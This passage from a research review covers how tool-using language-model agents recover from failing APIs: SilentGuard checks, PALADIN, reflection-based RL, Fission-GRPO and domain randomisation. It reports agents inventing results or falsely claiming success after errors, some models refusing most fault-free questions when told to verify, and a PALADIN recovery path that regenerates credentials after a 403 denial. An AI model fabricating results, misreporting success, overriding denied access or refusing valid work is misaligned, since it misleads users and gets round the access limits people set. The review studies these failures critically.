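1. It sends the same request again and releases the new count only if that one passes.
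2. If the new count also fails, it removes the number from the return and tells the agent that it could not verify the result.
3. It accepts only a verified count as the final answer. After rejecting two others, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

For other requests, SilentGuard can compare the parameter names with the API's published list, or check that every returned record meets the conditions.

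### Evidence, permission and enforcement

The main experiment used seven open-weight models and 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records. The API returned only a count, so the agents could not inspect the records. Each fault repeated on every call. The table compares several remedies, with results averaged over the seven models.

| Remedy | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
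|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Checklist in the prompt | 72.3% | 84.1% |
| General warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Instruction to run the identity check | 56.2% | 76.6% |
| Second model judges each count without seeing the check, harness blocks suspect counts | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Warning from the harness when the check fails | 70.1% | 86.3% |
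| The same warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Dip and colleagues conclude that agents need to see the results of the check, because permission to abstain and a second model's opinion achieved almost nothing without them. They also conclude that this evidence is not enough by itself, because most agents that read the warning still reported the number. These agents often noticed the problem, and 40% of the wrong answers after an earlier version of the warning mentioned it. Adding permission to abstain made a large difference on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% between models. With SilentGuard, that share was at most 4% for every model.

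They therefore argue that the harness, not the model, should determine what happens to a count that fails an exact check. This argument is strong for a developer who wants the same protection with any model, but weaker for some individual models. With the warning and permission to abstain, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in only 2.3% of runs with a fault, while two other versions of GPT-5.6 still did so in 35.9% and 45.1%. However, Sol answered 86.1% of fault-free questions correctly with those instructions, compared with 100% with SilentGuard.

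Adding the harness's warning to the prompt is still a prompt-only method, but unlike a fixed instruction, the warning contains the result of a test on the specific tool output. The argument from missing evidence therefore does not apply to it, though the harness has to do extra work to produce it.

The experiment also tests the objection that a model can look for evidence itself. When instructed to run the identity check, the three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of runs with a fault. But their accuracy on fault-free questions fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused to answer most of them. These models had access to the evidence but still did not use it well.

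SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by having agents decline to answer. In runs with a fault, agents using it said the count could not be determined 95.8% of the time, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the lost answers were correct counts that agents withheld because of a fault that affected only SilentGuard's extra queries. The researchers estimate that if a quarter of runs had a fault, unprotected agents would answer 90% of questions, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, agents would answer 67% of questions, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong.

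On nine real APIs, the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation the agents read. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5% because the agents could rewrite their requests. The identity contributed little to this improvement, since comparing the parameter names with the published list worked just as well on its own (21.0% wrong).

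### Where no exact check exists

Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations in 13 public APIs and found an exact check for 61 of them. All 43 operations that search or list records allow such a check, but only 5 of the 16 that look up a single record do. For the remaining operations, including a typical request for one price or one patient's test result, the published parameter list may be the only thing to compare the value with. These APIs are well documented, and the researchers expect exact checks to be less common for tools that are undocumented or return free text.

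Even where an identity exists, checking it detects only inconsistency, so finding errors that agree with each other requires an independent source. If the lamp catalogue stopped updating last month, it may still return 212, 128 and 340, which add up. Similarly, the euro-dollar rate multiplied by the dollar-yen rate should roughly equal the euro-yen rate, but last week's three rates also pass this test. When the researchers simulated an API whose false counts agreed with each other, the check caught at most 2.8% of them.

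The count identity also assumes that every record either meets a condition or does not. It can fail on a correct API if some records have no value for the condition, or if totals change between queries.

For tools without an exact check, SilentGuard uses rules inferred from earlier correct returns, such as "the price is always positive". If a rule has held in *n* examples, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2). It withholds a return only if this estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples, and otherwise adds a warning. In ToolMaze, no rule had more than 52 examples, so SilentGuard could only warn. With these warnings and a repeated call, agents completed 36.0% of the tasks that contained silent errors, compared with 32.7% with a checklist and warnings from the same kind of rules but no repeated call. The improvement came from errors that affected only the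 first call.

### Limits that retraining might remove

Prompting sometimes fails even when the model has the information it needs. Retraining could help in these cases because it can change how the model uses that information.

- Retry loops. After a fault, the agents in Kraishan's study called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the fault. Most changed the arguments, and fewer than 2% repeated an identical call three times. When an error message shows that no retry will work, a model could learn from examples or rewards to stop.
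- Noticing a conflict without acting on it. Some agents question a return in their reasoning and then use it anyway. In a small test, Dip and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4-mini to refuse when a warning from the check appeared. On types of fault that were not in its training, wrong answers fell from 73.3% to 6.7%, but only while the harness still supplied the check.
- Instructions neglected in long tasks. Kraishan suggests that an instruction to check results may lose its force while an agent is carrying out a plan, but did not test this. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* cites earlier work in which models followed instructions less reliably as prompts accumulated more of them. A trained habit would not depend on a sentence many turns back, though it might weaken in long tasks for other reasons.

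Training can also improve sensitivity. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool would help in a given situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. Supervised training on the correct answers made models better at telling helpful from unhelpful actions, while steering their internal activations mainly changed how readily they answered "yes". Each question included all the necessary facts, so the result does not extend to a stale rate that looks current.

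### Limits that retraining shares

Other limits remain whatever the model's weights.

- Missing information. A retrained model that reads 1.12 has no more evidence about today's rate than a prompted one. It may have learned that this service is often stale, but a developer could put that in a prompt too. When the simulated API gave consistent false counts, the fine-tuned Phi-4-mini was wrong every time.
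- No alternative tool. In Kraishan's study, removing a tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. Agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 39.9% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. Kaynar and colleagues found that access can matter more than persistence. When they let agents repair file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 4.2%, so an agent also needs the ability to use the access it has.
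- No guarantee of compliance. Prompts and training both change how likely a model is to stop, check or report a failure, but neither makes it certain. A harness can enforce a rule, for example by withholding a count, but only for errors that its checks detect.

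## Supervised training on examples of recovery

An agent that keeps repeating a request after an HTTP 403 "forbidden" error already has the information it needs to stop. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach it a better response if the training transcripts contain one. Ordinary tool-use transcripts rarely do, because developers collect them mainly from tasks that went well.

### The gap in ordinary training

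According to *SENTINEL (2026)*, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a direct way to teach an agent the format of tool calls and the usual steps of a task. But if the inventory API returns a number in every training transcript of a lamp order, the model gets no practice with a 503 error and may carry on with the order as if the error were data.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Lewandowska, AAAI workshop, 2026) tested ToolLLaMA and Gorilla, two 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on successful tool use. When each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, ToolLLaMA's task completion rate fell from 75.8% to 52.1% and Gorilla's from 71.2% to 45.3%. Across these two agents and GPT-4 Turbo, the agent treated an error as valid data after 18.3% of the faults, invented a successful result after 12.7%, and stopped and explained the problem after only 7.7%.

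Those figures don't isolate the effect of training, since GPT-4 Turbo's success also fell, from 84.5% to 68.9%. In PALADIN, Vuddanti and colleagues provide a closer comparison by testing models before and after training on successful transcripts from ToolBench, a large collection of tasks for real web APIs. Their test includes both working and failing tools. Training raised Gemma-3-12B's task success from 23.6% to 57.4%, but its recovery rate only from 23.8% to 32.8%. Qwen-2.5-14B's task success rose from 37.5% to 60.4%, but it recovered from slightly fewer failures than before. Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate, however, rose from 21.8% to 49.2%, so successful transcripts can sometimes teach recovery too.

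*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes? (2026)* tested 12 models on dialogues with inserted errors. The models reliably spotted users' errors but struggled with the assistant's. They were also much worse at finding and repairing their own earlier mistakes than at judging someone else's dialogue.

### How researchers make failure data

A training example for recovery pairs a conversation in which a tool or API call has failed with a good continuation. An agent that handles failures badly produces many such conversations but few good continuations, so researchers usually construct the examples.

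*ReGRPO (2026)* expresses the idea compactly. Let *x* be the conversation so far, *a*<sup>fail</sup> a failed tool call, *o*<sup>fail</sup> what came back, *z* a written reflection on the failure and *a*\* the corrected call. Training maximizes

$$P(z,a^{*}\mid x,a^{\text{fail}},o^{\text{fail}})$$

If the model had asked for "forty" lamps, *z* might be "the quantity must be a number" and *a*\* the same order with the number 40. The failed call appears only to the right of the bar, so the model receives it as input but isn't trained to reproduce it. Ordinary SFT on the whole transcript would make the mistake more probable, along with the correction. When the tool is at fault, the first call was correct and only the continuation needs to change.

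Researchers can create the failure in a training example by simulating a broken tool or corrupting a correct call. The repair can come from a stronger model, a human expert or the original transcript. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO (2026)* points out that examples collected in advance may stop matching the model's mistakes as training changes the model.

### How PALADIN builds its transcripts

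PALADIN uses simulated tool failures and repairs from a stronger model:

1. Failure. A simulator takes a task and its tools from ToolBench and inserts a chosen error at a chosen step, such as a timeout, a 503 or a truncated response.
2. Cut. A program finds the first error in the transcript and removes everything after it.
3. Repair. GPT-5 receives the task, the tool descriptions, the conversation up to the error and a dictionary of recovery strategies. It writes the rest of the transcript, in which the agent may retry, correct its request, switch tools or stop with an explanation. GPT-5 puts the tag "Recovery:" before each corrective step.
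4. Balance. About a fifth of the final collection consists of transcripts without a failure, so that the model also practises ordinary tool use.

The resulting dataset contains more than 50,000 transcripts. Vuddanti and colleagues compiled the dictionary of over 50 kinds of failure from developer forums, technical documentation, engineering blogs and earlier research. After a 500 "internal server error", for example, the agent should retry at growing intervals and give up after three or four attempts. After a 404 "not found", it should check the address and then try another tool.

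The paper's advice is not always consistent. A table recommends stopping after a 403 error and reporting the missing permission, but a longer recovery path for 401, 403 and 407 errors has the agent refresh its access tokens and even regenerate its credentials. That could be harmful if someone denied the agent access on purpose.

The written repairs seem to be important. When Vuddanti and colleagues trained models on the injected failures without GPT-5's continuations, the agents tended to retry once and then fail to switch tools when they should. The researchers say recovery and task success both fell, but give no figures.

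### Training and retrieval in PALADIN

The training objective adds a term for recovery to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PALADIN}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

Each term is a loss, a number that falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the example text. The first term covers successful transcripts, and the second covers only the text after the "Recovery:" tags. A larger λ makes training weight repairs more heavily relative to everything else an agent has to write.

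Vuddanti and colleagues did not adjust all of each model's weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices, called adapters. If *W* is a matrix of original weights, the model uses

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*B* has only *r* columns and *A* has only *r* rows, so together they contain far fewer numbers than *W*. PALADIN sets *r* to 16 and α to 32. At that rank, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix.

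A developer can remove the LoRA adapter to restore the original model, just as they can remove a prompt, but the adapter can affect every task while it is in use. Vuddanti and colleagues chose LoRA partly to preserve the model's existing abilities, but SFT can still lower clean accuracy, which they don't report separately.

The trained agent also receives help while it works. When a tool call fails, a program finds the closest match to the error in a bank of at least 55 example failures, each paired with a recovery action. If the inventory API returns a 503, the action might be to wait before retrying. Vuddanti and colleagues write that the system then executes the recovery action, but they don't make clear whether the model reads it as advice or the harness carries it out. If the harness only adds the text to the conversation, this part of PALADIN is a prompt-only method, similar to the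 notes that Woo and colleagues insert after failed calls.

### Where PALADIN's gains come from

The table shows recovery rates on PaladinEval, the researchers' own benchmark.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes only | Trained on recovery, no retrieval | Trained on recovery, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
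| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Compared with no training, recovery training alone added 27 to 38 percentage points, and retrieval added another 15 to 31. Retrieval accounts for 28 of the 66 points gained for Gemma and more than half of the gain for Llama. Much of PALADIN's improvement therefore depends on retrieval during the task.

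Without retrieval, training on recovery transcripts did not always work better than training on successful ones. Llama recovered about equally often with either kind of training, and Gemma completed 57.3% of tasks after recovery training and 57.4% after training on successes. Gemma, Llama and AM-Thinking all made more false claims of success after recovery training alone than after training on successes. Gemma falsely claimed success after 35% of failures with recovery training alone, 32% with training on successes, and 71% with neither. Adding retrieval to recovery training reduced the figure to 17%.

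A caption in the paper describes the runs without retrieval as tests on unseen kinds of error, so they may not have used the same failures as the runs in the other columns.

More importantly, Vuddanti and colleagues report no run in which an untrained model received the same recovery examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires retraining. If retrieval alone would have raised Gemma's recovery rate to 80%, for example, training would have added only ten points for a developer who already used retrieval, instead of the 38 it added on its own. If untrained Gemma couldn't use the examples at all, the whole gain would require training.

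The nearest comparison is a baseline named after CRITIC, an earlier method in which a model criticizes and revises its own work. In the baseline, a separate Gemma-12B model checks each tool return for errors. The agent can then choose from ready-made recovery actions and has up to three attempts per error. Its recovery rates were 76.3% with Gemma, 81.7% with Qwen, 89.9% with AM-Thinking and 63.4% with Llama. These rates are 8 to 15 points higher than those for recovery training without retrieval.

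The paper does not specify whether the agents in this baseline were trained. If they were untrained, good advice at run time helped more than retraining alone. The baseline is not a prompt-only method, because the critic adds model calls. It also only approximates CRITIC, which does not supply ready-made repairs. Vuddanti and colleagues gave the baseline access to recovery actions with a probability of 0.7, so PALADIN's more reliable access to advice may explain some of its lead of 6 to 16 points.

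### How far to trust the figures

GPT-5 wrote the repairs in PALADIN's training data, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results. The grader followed guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies for each task. For example, when an outside service is temporarily unavailable, the agent is expected to identify the service, wait and retry. This arrangement could favour an agent that has learned GPT-5's style of repair and can look up standard recovery actions. The grader might also accept repairs that work in the simulator but would fail with a real API. The researchers used fixed settings to make the grading repeatable, but repeatable grades can still be wrong, and the paper reports no comparison with human grades.

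Vuddanti and colleagues also mislabel their headline gains. They describe the rise from 32.76% to 89.68% as "+57% relative", but it is a rise of 57 percentage points, or 174% in relative terms. Their "+66% relative" improvement over the untrained model is likewise 66 percentage points.

Some results differ between parts of the paper. Gemma's task success with the full system is 78.4% in the results table and 87.4% in the text. Removing retrieval lowers it to 57.3%, so the apparent benefit of retrieval is either 21 or 30 points, depending on which figure is used. The model is Gemma-12B in the results and Gemma-27B in the training details. On the project page, Vuddanti and colleagues list a task success rate of 91%, higher than any in the paper.

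The evidence for generalization has a similar problem. Apart from Gemma's disputed task success, the paper's figures for errors the models had never seen match those in the main results table after rounding, so they can't serve as independent confirmation. The paper also reports that agents kept 95.2% of their recovery performance in a separate test with unfamiliar APIs. Most of the remaining errors involved authentication and pagination, where an API spreads its results over several pages.

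Recovery also takes some extra steps. The efficiency scores imply that Gemma averaged 3.2 steps per task with PALADIN and 2.1 without training. An untrained agent that gives up early also takes few steps, so the lower number is not necessarily better.

### Teaching a model to diagnose its mistakes

PALADIN's training data covers both faulty tools and faulty requests. *Failure makes the agent stronger* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the agent's own mistakes. Its method, structured reflection, teaches a model to follow a failed call with a short diagnosis and then a corrected call.

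They begin with a correct transcript and spoil one step. In the lamp order, the four kinds of damage might look like this:

- Wrong order. The agent tries to place the order before it has checked the stock.
- Redundant call. It requests the same stock count twice.
- Missing call. It skips the stock check, so the next call lacks the information it needs.
- Wrong arguments. It gives a number where the inventory API expects the name of an item.

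A language model then invents an error message to match the damaged step. In a separate prompt, a language model receives both the correct and the damaged step and writes a diagnosis. Two human annotators edited the diagnoses for about 5,000 transcripts over 18 days. They did not have to write the corrected calls, because the original transcripts already contained them. The model writing each diagnosis could compare the wrong call with the right one, but the trained model has to work out the problem from the error alone.

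The four kinds of damage are less varied than their names suggest. In the simplified instructions that Su and colleagues publish, the wrong-order and missing-call examples both end in a call with empty arguments. A model could therefore solve many of the examples by learning to fill in missing fields.

### The reward for a good repair

Su and colleagues trained their main models with reinforcement learning (RL) rather than SFT, though they used the same examples to judge each attempt. A score *S* combines three parts:

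$$S=\frac{w_r s_{\text{ref}}+w_c s_{\text{call}}+w_f s_{\text{final}}}{w_r+w_c+w_f}$$

The first part, *s*<sub>ref</sub>, measures how closely the model's diagnosis resembles the reference diagnosis, from 0 to 1. The second, *s*<sub>call</sub>, is 1 if every tool name and argument matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The third, *s*<sub>final</sub>, measures the similarity of the final message. The *w* terms are weights, and the formula leaves out any part that the reference does not contain.

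The reward is then *S* × *F*, where *F* is a format factor between 0 and 1 that falls when the model leaves out a required part, adds an unwanted one or makes the wrong number of calls.

Suppose the diagnosis has a weight of 0.2, the call has a weight of 0.8 and there is no final message. A model whose diagnosis scores 0.7 receives a reward of 0.94 if the call is right, but only 0.14 if one argument is wrong. Early in training, nearly every attempt may receive a reward close to zero, which leaves the algorithm little to learn from. When the reward falls below a small threshold, Su and colleagues therefore replace it with one based on the overall similarity between the attempt and the reference.

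Exact matching makes the score easy to calculate, but it penalizes other repairs that would work. If the reference repair is to repeat the inventory request with a corrected item name, an agent that finds the same count in the daily report earns nothing for its call. A diagnosis that names the wrong cause can also earn a reward if its wording resembles the reference.

### Results on small models

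Su and colleagues tested three models on Tool-Reflection-Bench, a set of about 1,000 damaged transcripts made the same way as the training data. They also tested them on multi-turn conversations from the BFCL benchmark, in which the model must handle every turn correctly. The table shows success before and after RL.

| Model | Repair on the first attempt | Repair in at least one of five attempts | BFCL conversations |
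|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% → 4.7% | 6.8% → 26.4% | 5.1% → 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4% → 9.3% | 8.0% → 11.4% | 11.0% → 14.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.6% → 14.9% | 10.6% → 19.5% | 16.3% → 20.8% |

All three improved on both tests but remained unreliable. Llama still left more than 95% of the damaged calls unrepaired on its first attempt. The five-attempt score is more favourable because only one of the five attempts has to succeed. An agent in use would need a way to recognize the successful attempt, or an error message that prompted it to try again.

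The benchmark's format may also explain some of the gain. The test items contain the same four kinds of damage as the training examples, so a trained model has practised both the task and the expected form of the answer. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such practice, repaired only 6.1% of the test items on the first attempt. BFCL is a better test of whether the skill carries over, and gains there were smaller, at 2.0 to 4.5 points. The models improved least on tasks with a missing function. Su and colleagues conclude that choosing the right tool is harder to learn than correcting arguments.

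The Llama experiments also compared RL with prompting and with SFT. The prompted model received no additional training and was told to give a short diagnosis and one corrected call, with as few changes as possible.

| Remedy | Repair on the first attempt | Repair in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Prompt | 1.5% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 3.2% | 16.9% |
| RL | 4.7% | 26.4% |

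Over five attempts, the prompt produced more than half of SFT's gain without any training. RL did best, though its first-attempt lead over SFT is about 15 of the 1,000 items and could be partly due to chance.

Su and colleagues did not test larger models, which may have less to gain. They also acknowledge that their four kinds of damage leave out some failures that occur in real use, such as partial outages, noisy tool outputs and APIs that change over time.

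### Fine-tuning on synthetic tool failures

In Lewandowska's experiment, the failures come from the tools rather than from the agent. Her software intercepts some tool calls and returns an invented failure instead of the real result. These failures include error codes, empty or implausible data, and permanently unavailable tools.

Each training example contains the situation, the agent's call, the invented failure and a recommended next action from an expert or a program. As in PALADIN, the loss adds a term for these recovery actions to the ordinary loss on successful transcripts. Lewandowska compared the fine-tuned ToolLLaMA-7B with the original model, and with the original model prompted to reason explicitly about each tool output before proceeding. The software injected a failure into 30% of calls.

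| Measure | Original | Reasoning prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52.1% | 55.8% | 62.3% |
| Recovery rate | 35.7% | 41.2% | 51.8% |
| Errors correctly identified | 40.1% | 55.3% | 68.9% |
| Tasks ending in a loop, crash or nonsense | 34.2% | 30.5% | 22.1% |

The prompt improved error identification about half as much as fine-tuning did, but improved recovery only a third as much. This fits the idea that a model can notice a problem without responding well to it, and that training helps with the response. Failures increased the fine-tuned model's average number of steps by 25.5%, compared with 44.4% for the original model.

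However, the prompt was a fairly weak baseline. It included an instruction to reason more but no guidance on when to retry, switch or stop, while the fine-tuned model had been trained on recommended actions for each kind of failure. A prompt with the same recovery rules would have been a fairer comparison.

Lewandowska tested fine-tuning on only one 7-billion-parameter model. She does not report how many examples she used, the training settings or whether the fine-tuned model completed as many tasks when every tool worked. The recovery rate is also generous, since it can count an agent as having recovered if it identifies the fault and takes a plausible next step, even if that step fails. She also does not break down the fine-tuned model's results by type of failure. The original ToolLLaMA recovered from 40.3% of error codes and similar faults but only 25.7% of malformed, empty or implausible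 results, so the overall gain could have come mostly from the easier group.

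## Reinforcement learning with failing tools

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good recoveries before training starts. RL learns from the model's own attempts instead, but it has nothing to reward unless the model sometimes recovers, and a model that handles failures badly may never do so.

### How GRPO compares attempts

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which judges each attempt against the average of its group, or a close variant. The algorithm converts the reward *r<sub>i</sub>* of attempt *i* into an advantage:

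$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here μ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards differ), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes the text of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The algorithm also limits how far one update can change these probabilities.

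Suppose the inventory API returns a 503 error on the first call, and the model attempts the lamp order eight times. An attempt earns 1 if the model retries and completes the order, and 0 otherwise.

| Successful attempts | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
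| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In GRPO, a success in a group of eight attempts has the largest advantage when it is the only one, so the model can learn a lot from a rare recovery. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all eight succeed, but then the model has little left to learn from that task.

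### Why failure alone teaches little

Groups without a successful tool call can be common. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), models that read both images and text tried a tool in only about 30% of attempts during GRPO training. When they did, every tool-using attempt in the group was wrong on about 40% of questions. If attempts without a tool succeeded on some of those questions, GRPO would have taught the models to avoid tools on them.

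Partial credit can produce reward differences within a group, but these differences aren't always useful. If seven failed attempts earn 0.1 and the eighth earns 0.2, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would have if it were the group's only full success. It may have earned the extra credit for a tidier tool call rather than a better response to the error.

A penalty also doesn't show the model what to do instead. Suppose that in one attempt in a mixed group, the model responds to the 503 by inventing a stock count. GRPO makes that response less probable, but the model could then invent a different count or retry endlessly. The penalty applies to the whole attempt, so it also discourages the correct inventory request at the start. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* cites earlier work in which such penalties suppressed valid steps in failed attempts.

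### How Fission-GRPO works

Fission-GRPO turns each failed tool call into a new exercise that begins just after the failure:

1. **Ordinary training.** The model makes eight attempts at the next step of a conversation, and standard GRPO updates the weights.
2. **Finding failures.** A program compares each attempt with the correct tool call. Half of the correctness score depends on choosing the right function and half on the arguments. A call to the right function with one of two arguments completely wrong scores 0.75. Any score below 1 counts as a failure, as does a badly formatted call.
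3. **Writing an error message.** Badly formatted calls receive a fixed message. For other failures, a second language model, the error simulator, reads the conversation, the failed call and the correct call. It then writes one or two sentences in the style of an API. If the model had asked for the item "white lamp", the message might be "ERROR: unknown item 'white lamp'. Colour is a separate field."
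4. **Extending the conversation.** The software adds the failed call and the error message to the conversation and stores the result.
5. **Sampling recoveries.** Once enough failures have accumulated, the model makes a new group of attempts from each stored conversation, starting with the most recent.
6. **Updating on the recoveries.** GRPO calculates advantages within each new group and updates the weights again.

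In the lamp example, all eight original attempts might use the wrong item name, in which case the model learns nothing from them. If two of eight new attempts correct the call after reading the error message, each of those two has an advantage of +1.73, and GRPO reinforces the recovery. Taking the newest failures first keeps the exercises close to the mistakes the model still makes, whereas PALADIN's data set stays fixed during training.

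The simulator is a Qwen3-32B model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples with error messages written by Claude Sonnet 4. Because its input includes the correct call, its error messages could reveal the answer. Two human annotators judged 96% of 100 sampled messages free of such leaks, but the paper's example of an acceptable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", contains the correct value. Real APIs sometimes list accepted values too, so such a message is realistic, but it makes recovery easy.

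### What Fission-GRPO achieved

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, which allows up to 20 retries per error. They also used TAU-Bench and TAU2-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of shops, airlines and a telecom company. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and test | Untrained | Standard GRPO | Fission-GRPO |
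|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, BFCL | 7.80 | 17.12 | 20.38 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 19.37 | 36.38 | 40.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, BFCL | 28.75 | 42.75 | 46.75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TAU-Bench retail | 6.1 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, TAU-Bench retail | 19.1 | 20.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, TAU-Bench retail | 35.7 | 39.1 | 51.3 |

The 8B model gained 18 points on BFCL, 14 from standard GRPO and four from the recovery exercises. The recovery rate, here the share of tasks with at least one error that the agent still completed, rose by an average of 5.7 points. Success without any error also rose, by 1.75 points, so the better recovery did not reduce ordinary competence.

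Across the five TAU settings and three model sizes, Fission-GRPO beat standard GRPO in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. In nine of the 15, it had the best score of all the RL methods tested. Its largest gain over GRPO was 17.4 points, for the 4B model in TAU-Bench retail.

Most of the improvement comes from the simulator's error messages, which are written by a model that has read the answer. When the researchers replaced these messages with a fixed request to check the function name and parameters, the 8B model reached 44.00%, 1.25 points above standard GRPO, so practice at recovering helps somewhat by itself. The simulator's messages added another 2.75 points. For the two smaller models, the messages accounted for about four-fifths of the gain. The tests don't use the simulator, so the trained models have to rely on the benchmark's own feedback.

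Fission-GRPO keeps its advantage when standard GRPO receives as many updates. With 432 updates each, the 8B model scored 41.75% with GRPO and 46.75% with Fission-GRPO. With 312 updates each, the scores were 43.75% and 46.12%. These comparisons exclude the compute used to run the 32-billion-parameter simulator. GRPO's score differs by two points between the two runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

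Training used 630 examples and one machine with eight H800 graphics processors (GPUs). Preparation took more data, because the researchers filtered those examples from about 2,000 synthetic conversations and needed another 2,000 examples to train the simulator.

One test conversation shows the behaviour that the researchers hoped to teach. The agent had moved a log file into another folder and then had to search it. The model trained with standard GRPO guessed at the file's location and invented a parameter for the command that lists files. The model trained with Fission-GRPO searched for the file, changed to the right folder and completed the task.

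However, its errors mostly come from the model's own faulty calls rather than from outages or wrong data. The simulator's instructions assume that the call was incorrect and list causes such as invented parameters and calls in the wrong order. Repeating the same call is therefore always wrong in these exercises, although it is the right response to a temporary 503 error. A model might learn to change correct calls whenever it gets an error, and the experiments do not test for this.

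### Training without runtime failures

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked whether RL can improve recovery from tool failures that never occur in training. Their method, ToolRL-DR, adapts domain randomization from robotics. Engineers who train a robot in simulation vary the friction, masses and textures so that the real world is more likely to resemble something the robot encountered in training. ToolRL-DR instead varies the text around a tool call.

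The benchmark has 22 kinds of disturbance, each linked to a bug report from real agent software or to earlier research. The categories come from the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts on incomplete information.

| Category | Example | Kinds | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos in the user's request | 4 | Yes |
| Action | A second tool with the same name as the right one | 6 | Yes |
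| Reward | Tool names that misleadingly suggest low cost or high speed | 6 | Yes |
| Transition | An error in place of the first tool return | 6 | No |

"Reward" here means the information an agent uses to choose between tools, such as their stated cost. The training reward stays the same.

The benchmark applies these disturbances to 199 short tasks from five existing collections. For a transition failure, the harness intercepts the model's first tool call and returns a fixed error message. The model then gets one more turn and succeeds if it makes the correct call.

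Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 3,900 examples, each with one of the 16 other disturbances. Their main baseline, ToolRL-Clean, is a public model trained from the same weights with the same procedure, but on undisturbed examples. They also tested the untrained model and one trained with SFT on clean data. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | Untrained | SFT, clean data | RL, clean data | RL, varied data |
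|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 60.8 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Timeout | 54.3 | 3.5 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| HTTP 429, too many requests | 19.1 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| HTTP 401, invalid credentials | 19.6 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| HTTP 500, server error | 39.7 | 2.0 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Malformed response | 54.3 | 2.5 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Response in an unexpected format | 35.7 | 2.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| Average of the six failures | 37.1 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |

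The main result is that runtime failures lowered accuracy less after RL on varied data than after RL on clean data. Average accuracy with a runtime failure was 23.1 points below accuracy without a disturbance after RL on varied data, compared with 31.5 points after RL on clean data. This 27% reduction in the gap was statistically significant.

The untrained model's gap was 23.7 points, so RL on clean data had widened the gap and the varied data brought it back to about where it began. The model with varied training was about four points more accurate than the untrained one, a smaller improvement than one might expect from the 27% figure. Both models succeeded equally often after an HTTP 429 error.

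SFT on clean data did far more damage. The model handled ordinary tasks about as well as before but almost never made the correct call after an error. This supports the concern that a model learns little about recovery from transcripts without failures. Training on them also seems to have removed some of the model's existing ability to recover.

### Persistence and its limits

Zhou and colleagues infer that training on difficult inputs made the model more persistent. Across 1,194 runs with a runtime failure, the model trained on clean data failed 808 times, 380 of them without making a second tool call. The model trained on varied data failed 702 times, about 240 of them without a second call. Wrong second calls rose only from 428 to about 462, so most of the additional retries were correct.

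This doesn't show that the model learned when to retry. The benchmark rewards the correct call after every error, even a 401 message that the credentials are "invalid or expired". An agent that always repeated its call would do well, although it would fail on the permanent faults in ToolMaze, where it has to switch tools or stop. Each task also ends after the second turn, so the test can't reveal an endless retry loop.

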